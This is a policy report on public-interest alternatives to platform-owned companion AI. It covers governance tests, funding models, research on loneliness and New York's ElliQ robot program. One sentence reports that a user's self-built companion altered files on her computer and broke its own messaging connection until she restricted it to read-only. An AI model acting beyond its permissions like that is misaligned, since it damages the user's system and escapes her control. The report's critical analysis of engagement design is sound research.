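# Public-interest alternatives to platform-owned companion AI: existing models, governance, funding and competition

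## What companion AI is and what would make it public-interest

Companion AI is conversational software that people use for company, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Some companies sell products specifically for these uses. Replika, on the market since 2017, gives each user a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI, open to the public since 2022, lets people talk with characters that other users have written. Many people also seek emotional support from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not design as companions.

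People confided in chatbots long before the current technology. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that turned users' sentences back into questions, like a psychotherapist. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that users confided in it, to Weizenbaum's alarm. ELIZA picked its replies from a script by keyword, whereas today's companions run on large language models, which compose each reply afresh and can discuss almost any subject.

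Companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category", according to *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), which was written for Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center after a workshop that Anthropic helped to organise. On this view, any sufficiently capable chatbot can become a companion, with the same benefits and risks. Lawmakers have mostly used narrower definitions. California's law of October 2025 covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" across repeated conversations. New York's covers systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. According to Rijo, both exempt software that companies market for efficiency or technical help, so coverage still depends partly on marketing. A bill before the US Congress would be narrower still, covering only software whose "primary purpose"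 is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic conversation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

The wider definition is more useful for a public body. Many people who come to rely on a chatbot as a friend or therapist first used it for work tasks and came to trust it gradually, according to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. A council that launches a general assistant may therefore end up running a companion without intending to.

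### How a companion works

A language model keeps no record of a user from one reply to the next, so ordinary software around it supplies the continuity. When a message arrives, the software combines the persona (written instructions on who the character is and how it talks), a selection of stored memories and the recent conversation into one text, which the model continues with a reply. In many apps, users choose the character's background, persona, avatar and voice (*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, 2026).

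Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, give an unusually full specification of one such system. Their companion, Lita, ran for about a month in the office messaging service Slack, with nine of their colleagues at a Japanese company as users. Underneath was Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), which they hosted themselves and did not train further. The persona was a child of upper-primary-school age who answers casually in a sentence or two. Lita's memory had four parts:

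- the last 20 turns of conversation;
- up to 100 facts about each user;
- a short list of guesses about the user's habits, each with a confidence score;
- up to 50 first-person notes on what Lita had "noticed" about itself.

For each reply the software gave the model the eight highest-scoring notes and the two best guesses in each of four categories.

Lita also started conversations, using a simple process that is enough to make a character seem to think of someone during the day. Every three minutes, a loop generated a possible remark for each user, and a separate call to a language model determined whether to send it, with instructions to hold back when in doubt.

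Much of it did not work, and the users could not tell. The software was supposed to merge repeated observations about a user and raise its confidence in them. But it compared entries by splitting them at spaces, which written Japanese does not have, so the merging step never ran for either the guesses or the self-notes. The nine users still rated Lita's recall at about two thirds of the scale. Nine colleagues are too few for the rating to mean much, but the fault is documented, and Ikeda and Ishikawa found it only because they had the logs and the source code.

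Memory design can matter as much to the user as the choice of model. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model the whole raw conversation with giving it a memory organised into session summaries, separate episodes and a profile of the user. The organised version scored 11.4% higher on emotional intelligence across four models. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a language model did the scoring and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

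Some features exist only to make the software seem human. According to court documents from a 2024 Texas case, Character.AI's include typing indicators, an occasional "um", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. Other companions have a body, such as ElliQ, a robot that Intuition Robotics makes for older people.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use companion AI depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% said they used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026),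 using a broader question, puts the share of US internet users with significant emotional or social dealings with AI at 27%.

AI companions are common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Even if every respondent without one had an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. A service aimed only at isolated people would therefore miss most of these users.

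### Where the money comes from

Companies make money from companion AI through subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, often all in one product. Each can bring in more money when people use the product longer, though in different ways.

Subscriptions link revenue to use least directly. Replika offers simple chat free and charges for role-play, image generation and a choice of relationship status; Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. A flat fee does not rise with use, while every extra reply adds to the company's computing costs, so in theory the ideal subscriber pays each month and seldom writes. But the company needs subscribers not to cancel. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment keeps customers with AI companies, much as friends keep people on a social network. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company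 restored it within days.

Advertisers pay for attention, so income rises with the time users spend. They also pay to target people, and users tell companions about their diagnoses, fears and marriages. The pressure to sell advertising is strong because fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to figures from the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. OpenAI announced advertising on ChatGPT's free tier in January 2026 and promised to label it and keep it separate from the replies. Goutbeek doubts that such promises last and points to Facebook's early assurances about user control. That precedent may not hold for OpenAI, but a public body should not have to rely on OpenAI keeping its promises.

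Companion apps that sell in-app purchases can earn more when users are more deeply involved. Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan, a virtual currency at 100 units to the yuan, and paid chapters of its stories. Users who stay in a story longer have more chances to buy. *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes people who keep paying because of the time and feeling they have already put in, including one who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. With between one and three million monthly users, Maoxiang earned more on Chinese iPhones in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app, including ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, which has over 200 million daily users.

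This shows who would gain from tuning a companion product to keep people using it longer, for instance by training the model on whichever replies keep them talking. It does not prove that any particular company does so.

### Four questions

Most companion AI is platform-owned, meaning that one company controls the model, the persona, the stored conversations and the terms of use. The operator of a public-interest companion would have a duty to serve its users or the public, and no stake in how long users stay. Four questions test whether a service fits that description.

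- Who owns the service? It passes if the owner owes a duty to users or the public. The model, the persona and the stored conversations may have different owners, so the question needs asking of each.
- Who pays? It passes if nobody's income rises with time spent, messages sent or return visits.
- What has the operator tuned it to achieve? It passes if the aim is some benefit to the user that the operator has stated in advance and can measure.
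- Who can hold it to account? It passes if somebody outside the operator can find out how the service works and force a change.

Tuning needs a question of its own because the money does not settle it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects, among them four companions and four assistants that share the same machinery for memory and unprompted messages. The assistant GAIA stores what users state about themselves and excludes its own guesses. The companion Miru stores impressions that the model forms of the user, and treats a long silence as a reason to send a greeting. Another companion, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model produces to the user's phone unless the output contains an explicit marker for no action. A third, N.E.K.O, stops making contact after the user says goodbye. Anyone can read this code, and no subscription or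 advertisement explains the differences. The developers simply chose different defaults. (Feng and colleagues did not run the programs, so they can describe the settings but not how often users receive such messages.)

Here is how four common types of service do on the test.

| Type | Owner | Payment | Aim | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial app | Fails | Fails | Usually fails | Partly passes, through courts and regulators |
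| Commercial device bought by a state | Fails | Can pass | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Charity's chatbot | Passes for the service, often fails for the model | Depends on the funder | Usually passes on paper | Often weak |
| Model on the user's own computer | Largely passes | Passes | Depends on who wrote the defaults | The user can inspect it, but no operator answers for it |

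Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why ownership of a companion platform matters. Users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its board chose a court-supervised sale as the best way to "maximize value for all of our stakeholders". *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close without a suitable bid. In December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Courts and regulators had some power over the company throughout, but the roughly 12 million people who used the app each month had very little.

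The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 pilot in which New York State's Office for the Aging partnered with Intuition Robotics to try its companion robot, ElliQ, with older residents. Because the agency paid, the company did not have to sell the residents anything. But the company still owns the robot's software and persona, and the agency can see and change only what its contract allows. If officials judge the robot by how often residents talk to it, the company also has the same reason as an advertiser to want them to talk more.

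A charity starts from a better position because its trustees must serve its purpose. Ruchica S's *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* compares SnehAI, an Indian charity's chatbot, with companions that charge a monthly fee. But non-profit status determines only who owns the organisation. A charity may rent its model from a company that can change or withdraw it. It may also need somebody else's platform to reach people. SeniorTalk, a paid companion for older users, works through Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp, and a charity that did the same would put intimate conversations on Meta's services. Funders may also press a charity to attract large numbers of users. The people who use its chatbot rarely elect its trustees.

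The label "public" is no more reliable. It can mean state funding, as with ElliQ, or state ownership. Proposals for public AI, meaning models and computing that public or non-profit bodies provide for general use, mostly concern the model. Whoever builds a companion on that model would still decide its persona, what it remembers and when it sends unprompted messages.

Running the model at home removes the company from the conversation, so nobody earns money from making it longer. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) outlines such a companion on household hardware, with the persona and memories stored locally. It also warns that unprompted contact becomes a "persistent disturbance" unless users can set its frequency, topics and quiet hours. Open-source code makes such controls possible but not necessarily likely, as Miru's default shows. Building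 a companion oneself also doesn't mean owning all of it. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, six of them with no earlier programming experience. These companions ran on general-purpose models, in some cases through a company's official app with added memory files.

Accountability is weakest here, because people who run their own companion have no operator to complain to. One of the ten found that her companion had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, and she cut its permissions to read-only herself.

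## Deciding whether to offer a companion, and to whom

A council or charity could pass these four tests and still do better not to offer a companion. Some researchers think companions help lonely people, some critics want commercial ones taken off the market, and others would rather spend the money on human company.

### The arguments for and against

The first reason to offer a companion is that people already use them. A third of the young people in Gallup's survey did, and they are unlikely to stop just because no public body offers one. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in the Greek newspaper To Vima that the best apps "really do work" against loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that software can reach people in remote places or with limited mobility more easily than schemes that depend on staff. Even *Social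 Snacks*, an essay from the US research institute Data & Society that is very critical of companion companies, acknowledges that many users would otherwise be isolated.

Existing use of companion apps is only a limited argument for offering a public one, though, because the public one may also attract people who had no companion before. For people who switch from Character.AI, a public companion only has to be better than Character.AI, but for people who had no companion, it has to be better than nothing, which is harder to show. An operator can tell the two groups apart by asking new users what they used before.

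Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that companions should be regulated like drugs and medical devices. Bernstein describes three layers of harm. Companions lack guardrails, so some have encouraged self-harm or held sexual conversations with minors. Companies that depend on engagement design them to create attachment. Companions may also replace the human relationships in which children learn social skills and adults maintain them. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Regulators could recall companions already on sale until they met the standard. Bernstein argues that the rule must apply to every company because one that makes its product less addictive on its own loses users to those that don't.

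The engagement problem should largely disappear with a public-interest companion, since the operator earns nothing from longer use. The guardrail problem remains because it depends more on competence than motive. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which companions are meant to have. Displacement is the hardest problem to avoid, because a kind and well-run companion may displace friends more effectively than a bad one. It is therefore reasonable for a public body to apply Bernstein's pre-launch test to its own companion, even where no law requires it. However, the brief leaves out therapy and elderly care, and is strongest on the risks to minors.

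Public Citizen, a US consumer group, opposes any use of software as a substitute for people. Its report, *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), argues that loneliness is a signal to seek company, much as hunger is a signal to eat. Software that soothes the feeling may remove the push to find people and so leave the user more isolated. This argument applies regardless of who owns the software. If it is right, people given a companion will spend less time with others, which researchers can test.

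Others would put the effort into human contact. Data & Society calls for accessible mental health care, working hours that leave time for friends, and public places where people can meet. Those reforms are large and slow, but a smaller option is regular phone calls. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite a four-week programme in which trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell. At that rate, one caller who spent 30 hours a week on the phone could keep up with 36 to 90 people, not counting the time between calls. A proposal for a companion should be compared with a programme like this. A telephone service would be less available than a chatbot, though, and would need night shifts to reach the people who talk to chatbots when they cannot sleep.

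### What happens to people who use one

The most cited evidence in favour comes from De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie or to another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness, on a 100-point scale, fell by about seven points after either kind of conversation and rose by about five among those who did nothing. Watching YouTube made no significant difference. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human conversation group.

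In a second experiment, 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported each day how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of about six points during a conversation, a small effect (0.20 standard deviations). However, loneliness also declined over the week among the people who had no chatbot. The gap between the groups did not widen, though it should have if each day's relief had added to the last.

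Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial and found the opposite. They asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. At the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and adds that the AI group found the conversations pleasant and saw less of friends and family, which is what Claypool's argument predicts.

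There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, a sample this size can detect very small effects, so the harm could be real but slight for most people. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), calculates that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. Second, the control group had no comparable daily task, and anyone told to talk about personal matters every day for a month may start to dwell on them, with or without AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

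In a trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or, as a control, writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, against 2% for both the chatbot and journal groups, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. Students in the chatbot group sent it eight to ten messages a day, about as many as the others sent their human partners. They also generally felt good while chatting with it, according to Freeland Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging*.

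The result suggests that changing who owns a companion is not enough to make it helpful. The researchers had no revenue to protect and had instructed the chatbot to listen actively, show empathy and help the student settle in, but it did no better than writing a sentence in a diary. It also did no worse, so the trial is not evidence of harm. Someone proposing a public companion needs another reason to think it will help, such as a design that gets users talking to other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also reports no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends.

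*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether having one is better than not having one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so this is a correlation. Claypool cites the trial as a sign that companions can worsen loneliness, but the trial alone cannot establish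 that.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a correlational Stanford study of Character.AI, surveyed 1,131 US users and analysed the chat histories of those willing to donate them. Heavier use at first appeared to go with higher well-being. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, however, it went with lower well-being, most strongly when they had come for companionship, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Just under 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the service, yet about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. An operator that asks people at sign-up whether they want a companion will therefore miss many who come to see their chatbot as one.

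Two studies followed people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict later disconnection, but people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small, and the researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

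Users' own accounts are much more positive. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects, compared with 25% of non-users asked about such relationships. People who disliked their companion had probably stopped using it before the study. The interviews in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* are more useful for explaining what people get from chatbots. Participants repeatedly said that they turned to chatbots when they were alone, often late at night or between other things. They knew that the chatbot was not a person. Some wanted a friend or a therapist and felt that they could reach neither. The researchers also ran focus groups, where participants began asking one another questions and offering advice, until the sessions became something like a support group. This is a small observation, but it suggests trying group meetings with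 the same people, which would be inexpensive.

### Why the results point different ways

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure loneliness. Suppose somebody scores 37 on a loneliness scale before a chat each evening, 31 afterwards and 37 again the next day. A researcher who measures before and after each chat will find relief every time, while one who measures at the beginning and end of the month will find no change. De Freitas and colleagues found a benefit right after the conversations, whereas the UBC and French researchers looked for a lasting change.

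The benefit of a companion also depends on what it is compared with. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can be better than fifteen minutes of doing nothing and still be worse than texting a classmate. Most people can spare the time for a single session, but Character.AI's users average well over an hour a day on the app, which must take time away from other activities.

Correlational studies have a different weakness. Because lonely people seek out companions, heavy users would be lonelier than light users even if the software had no effect on them, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that this happens to some extent. Self-selection cannot explain the French result, because the trial assigned participants to groups at random. But those participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion themselves may benefit more or become more attached.

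Talking to a companion seems to relieve loneliness during and just after the conversation, but the evidence for a lasting reduction is poor, and the largest trial suggests that daily use makes the average adult slightly worse off. None of these experiments tested a companion built to lead isolated people back to human company over several months, which is probably the best version of the public-interest idea. A public body that wants to try it should run the launch as an experiment, for instance by drawing lots to decide who gets the companion first and who waits. By the standard formula, about 800 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

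### Isolated older people

The argument for a companion is strongest for older people who see almost nobody, because it has little human contact to displace. They may be housebound, and two phone calls a week still leave many hours empty. Nearly 1,000 older New Yorkers took part in a pilot that reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, quoted by Osmonbekov, thinks a chatbot cannot replace human relationships but says "it's not nothing". Earlier research is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which robot pets and some other technologies did not significantly reduce loneliness, as well as more promising studies with older adults.

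The other findings may not carry over to very old people. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments and in the MIT and OpenAI trial were about 40 on average. The Stanford result is a reason for caution because people with small social networks fared worse with heavy use, but the participants were Character.AI users, who live very differently from a housebound 85-year-old.

The main danger is that the companion becomes an excuse for people to stop visiting. A council short of money could count a daily chat as social contact and cut its befriending scheme, and relatives might feel less need to ring. A council should not proceed if the budget for the companion would come out of visits or calls, or if no member of staff can act when a user mentions a fall, a missed meal or a wish to die. If it could reach the same people by telephone for similar money, it should do that first and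 consider software for the hours the callers cannot cover.

### Adults in general

For other adults, the likely benefit is a private place to talk when no one else is available. Data & Society's interviewees mentioned the price of therapy, wanting to talk in the middle of the night, and not wanting to burden friends. These are good reasons to use a companion, and a public service could provide one without advertising or a subscription.

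But the French trial sampled adults in general, and they ended up worse off. Even a slight average harm matters if a service reaches hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom already had other company. The heaviest users are also likely to include many people who are struggling. According to a Harvard case study that Claypool cites, Replika's internal research found that its heavy users were often dealing with trauma, serious illness, or losses such as divorce. The company considered making Replika a mental health app but decided against it, partly because of what might happen if a user came to harm.

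Launching to all adults is therefore hard to justify at present. A trial among people who already use a commercial companion is easier to defend, because the public companion only has to improve on what they have. The operator should not start the trial if it cannot measure loneliness or contact with other people, and should stop it if those given the public companion become lonelier or see less of other people than those still waiting for it.

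### Teenagers

Demand is most visible among teenagers. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, nearly three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used AI companions, and about a third had discussed something important with one instead of with a person. Claypool also cites a survey by the British charity Internet Matters in which 12% of the children who used companions said they had nobody else to talk to, rising to 23% among vulnerable children.

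Bernstein argues that adolescents learn to get on with people through disagreement and embarrassment among friends, and that an endlessly agreeable partner removes both. This challenges supporters' hope that a shy teenager could practise on a chatbot, where mistakes have no consequences. Bernstein also points to early research in which young people with weak social skills were the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the contact they needed. If that is right, the argument for practising on chatbots fails for the teenagers it is meant to help.

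The worst outcomes are also more severe here. Claypool lists eleven deaths that families, lawsuits or news reports link to chatbots, and four of the dead were under 18. Many of these accounts rest on one side's court filings, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Still, according to Claypool, the American Psychological Association and the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, advise against companions for teenagers. The experiments described above involved adults and university students, so they give no grounds for rejecting this advice.

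A public body should not offer teenagers a companion on this evidence. That could change if a trial with older adolescents, run with parents' knowledge and with counsellors on call, found a lasting benefit and no loss of time with friends. Until then, peer schemes are a better first choice, because simple texting worked well for students only slightly older. Some teenagers will get into a service meant for adults whatever its terms of use say, so the operator needs an arrangement with a youth helpline before the service opens to anyone.

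## Buying a companion from a company for public use

Public bodies that want a companion for isolated older people have mostly bought or leased an existing commercial product. This is the quickest way to start, since the company supplies the device, the software and the helpline. The best-documented example is New York State's programme, in which the state paid for the product and left most of the rest to the supplier.

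In May 2022 New York's Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 ElliQ robots to older residents. ElliQ is a tabletop robot with a touch screen and a lamp-like head that turns towards the user. It talks with users, plays music and games, reminds them to take medicine and places video calls. The programme began as a pilot but became a recurring item in the state budget, at about $700,000 a year, according to West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024).

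The number of people who have an ElliQ is hard to establish. News reports in August 2023 described a pilot with 800 users, but the following month Fortune (2023) put the number of recipients at just over 300, with 834 planned. By March 2026 the office had placed about 750 of the roughly 900 robots it had acquired, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), an AI-assisted local report that credits the figures to the Associated Press. The report also mentions waiting lists, so an official should be able to explain where the other 150 or so robots are. The company resets returned robots and sends them out again, so some may be between users, and more people may have had an ElliQ than there are robots.

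### From selection to return

County offices for the aging choose the recipients. Staff in Dutchess County ask candidates questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?", consult any caregivers and turn down people with dementia, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). Dor Skuler, co-founder of the supplier, Intuition Robotics, told WAMC that he has little formal influence over who gets a robot. But the company has some informal influence through its ElliQ guide for New York case managers, where it describes suitable clients, suggests ways to advertise the programme and offers to have its staff explain the robot to clients directly.

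The guide recommends giving the robot to people who spend most of their time at home and want more company. They must also speak English, have Wi-Fi and have no major problems with speech, sight, hearing or cognition. These rules probably exclude many of the people with the least company, since the office's average client is an 83-year-old woman who lives alone with at least four chronic conditions, according to the consultancy Guidehouse Insights. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, told WAMC that very lonely people are often less inclined to talk to others, and that a robot could make this worse.

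Screening also misses some people for whom a companion is unsuitable. A caseworker in Suffolk County told Newsday that she had taken an ElliQ back from a man whose cognitive problems made it unsuitable. She found out because she was still in touch with him, so a county that stops contacting people after delivery would miss such cases.

Once a client agrees, the case manager fills in a form, and the company assigns the client a robot and adds the case manager as a contact. According to the ElliQ installation guide, the case manager can bring the robot to the client's home a day later, with company staff helping by video or phone. People can now also apply through the company's website. ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now* page covers government programmes in five states. Applicants give their details to the company, which passes them to the public body, and successful applicants receive the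 robot by post. If there is no suitable programme, applicants go on a waiting list and get a discount code to buy an ElliQ themselves, so public programmes for lonely people can also bring the company private customers.

After installation, the robot starts many of the conversations. According to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), a camera and microphone detect when somebody is nearby, and an algorithm uses the person's habits, apparent mood and earlier responses to choose what to suggest. The robot starts conversations this way several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users. One man told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while, though he likes that it remembers things about him.

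Intuition Robotics set how often ElliQ makes these approaches after trying the robot with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019, but it never published the results academically. It also updates the software every three to four weeks, so a version that a county approves in January could be replaced a dozen times in its clients' homes by the end of the year. Outsiders cannot easily check what has changed. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary.

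The company collects all usage and interaction data for research and product development, but a case manager sees much less. If the client agrees, an app sends the case manager updates on matters such as pain, mood and unusual health readings. Under the company's guide, no one is expected to check these updates regularly or respond immediately. Clients control what the county learns about them, which is an advantage over a device that reports on them by default, but it also means that a client could tell the robot something alarming without any person knowing.

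Robyn Berger-Gaston of the Family Service League, a Long Island charity, asked Newsday what would happen if a user told ElliQ that they felt suicidal. The state's spokesman, Roger Noyes, replied that ElliQ may suggest calling a trusted contact but that the user decides whether to do so. According to the company's guide, the robot cannot detect falls and is not an emergency device. Users may reasonably come to expect help in an emergency anyway, especially if they have received it before. Fortune reported in 2023 that when one New Yorker fell in her TV room, ElliQ picked up her call and rang a neighbour and then her daughter.

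The company's descriptions of its data-sharing rules are hard to reconcile. It tells case managers that it never shares information unless the user instructs it to. Its code of ethics, reproduced in *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), requires "explicit and specific permission". But Broadbent and colleagues, who received user data for their paper, say that users consented through the privacy policy and terms of service. Users who accept general terms to get a free robot have hardly given specific permission for researchers to receive their data.

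Clients who no longer want the robot can call the company or their case manager, and the company collects it for free. When a client dies, the case manager arranges the return with the family. The company then clears the robot's data and prepares it for the next person. The guide's instructions on returns cover only the device, not any copies of the data on the company's servers. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what they would want done with such data after they die, because "we don't know the answers", as she told Sweatman (2026) in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. ElliQ can also record a user's life memories, which families may want to keep before the robot is returned.

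### The "95% reduction in loneliness"

On 1 August 2023, the state agency NYSOFA and its supplier, Intuition Robotics, jointly announced the programme's best-known result in *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). The local news report *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors* (2023) repeated the claim in the same terms. More plausibly, 95% of participants said they felt less lonely. That would be a much weaker claim than a fall in loneliness to a twentieth of its earlier level, and none of the experiments on chatbots found a reduction close to that size. If 102 out of 107 people feel very slightly less lonely, 95% of them have improved, but the average has barely changed.

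The figure comes from 107 older New Yorkers who had had an ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues, three of whom worked for Intuition Robotics. News reports often applied the result to the whole programme; Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*, for example, described 800 users. If just over 300 people had robots at about that time, the 107 were roughly a third of them. The figure excludes anyone who sent the robot back within a month, and those are the people most likely to have disliked it.

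Who asked the questions also matters. The company's approach was to have ElliQ itself present a short survey on loneliness, health, mood and quality of life after at least 30 days. Broadbent and colleagues do not explicitly say that the 107 New Yorkers answered this way, but they describe no other method. People may find it awkward to tell a robot in their living room that it has not helped, especially if they got it free and want to keep it.

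The bigger problem is that neither the state's claim nor the paper includes a loneliness score from before the robots arrived, or one for similar people without a robot. Some improvement was likely anyway, because counties choose people partly for being lonely at the time, and people chosen at a low point tend to be somewhat better a few months later. The woman who fell in her TV room had lost her husband of 65 years the previous November. She doubts she could have got through the following months without ElliQ, and she may be right, but grief also often eases with time.

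New York had most of what it needed for a better study. Case managers already asked clients about loneliness during screening, and the answers could have served as a baseline. According to Guidehouse Insights, the original plan was for caseworkers to track each user's health and loneliness and compare the results with those of the office's other clients. The company was also preparing a waiting list, which would have supplied people who wanted a robot but did not yet have one. The office could have asked everyone the same questions six months later. It instead released a summary of usage and self-reported benefits. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), a trade association notice, describes the pilot's data as unpublished.

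A wider survey by Intuition Robotics gives more detail but has similar weaknesses. The company approached 278 users across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and 173 replied. Of these, 80% reported less loneliness in the robot's presence, 74% thought their quality of life had improved, and 56% credited the robot with helping them connect with other people. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. If every non-respondent had disagreed about loneliness, the 80% would fall to about 50%. The loneliness question is also about how people feel while the robot is there, which is when chatbots seem to help most in the experiments.

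The survey is better evidence that people keep using the robot. On average, respondents had been registered for more than nine months and had used it for about seven, much longer than many devices for older people stay in use.

The state also presented heavy use as a success. Participants used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of about 23 minutes a day. At a later figure of 37 times a day, the same total would make the average interaction less than 40 seconds long. These exchanges seem closer to passing remarks than to the two hours a day that people spend on Character.AI, and they leave plenty of time for human company. But frequency is a poor measure of benefit, because a robot that speaks first several times a day will get many replies from people who are only being polite.

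Intuition Robotics seems ambivalent about whether more interaction with its robot, ElliQ, is better. Broadbent and colleagues write that a user's "trust" in ElliQ can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of their interactions, which is close to how an engagement-driven app would measure success. In its code of ethics, however, the company says that its AI should strengthen human relationships and limit how often it approaches the user each day, though it does not specify a maximum. Berlinger and colleagues conclude from the code that it is wrong to put interaction with the robot ahead of interaction with people. Two of Berlinger's co-authors, including Skuler, work for the company.

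Two ElliQ users whom WAMC interviewed show why a buyer should measure human contact directly. Rosemary Uzzo found a Facebook group of other owners and was planning gatherings with them. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and disliked her new surroundings, skipped bingo night at her apartment complex because she preferred talking to the robot. Both would probably count as satisfied in a survey, even though the robot had begun to replace one of the few times Lipham saw her neighbours.

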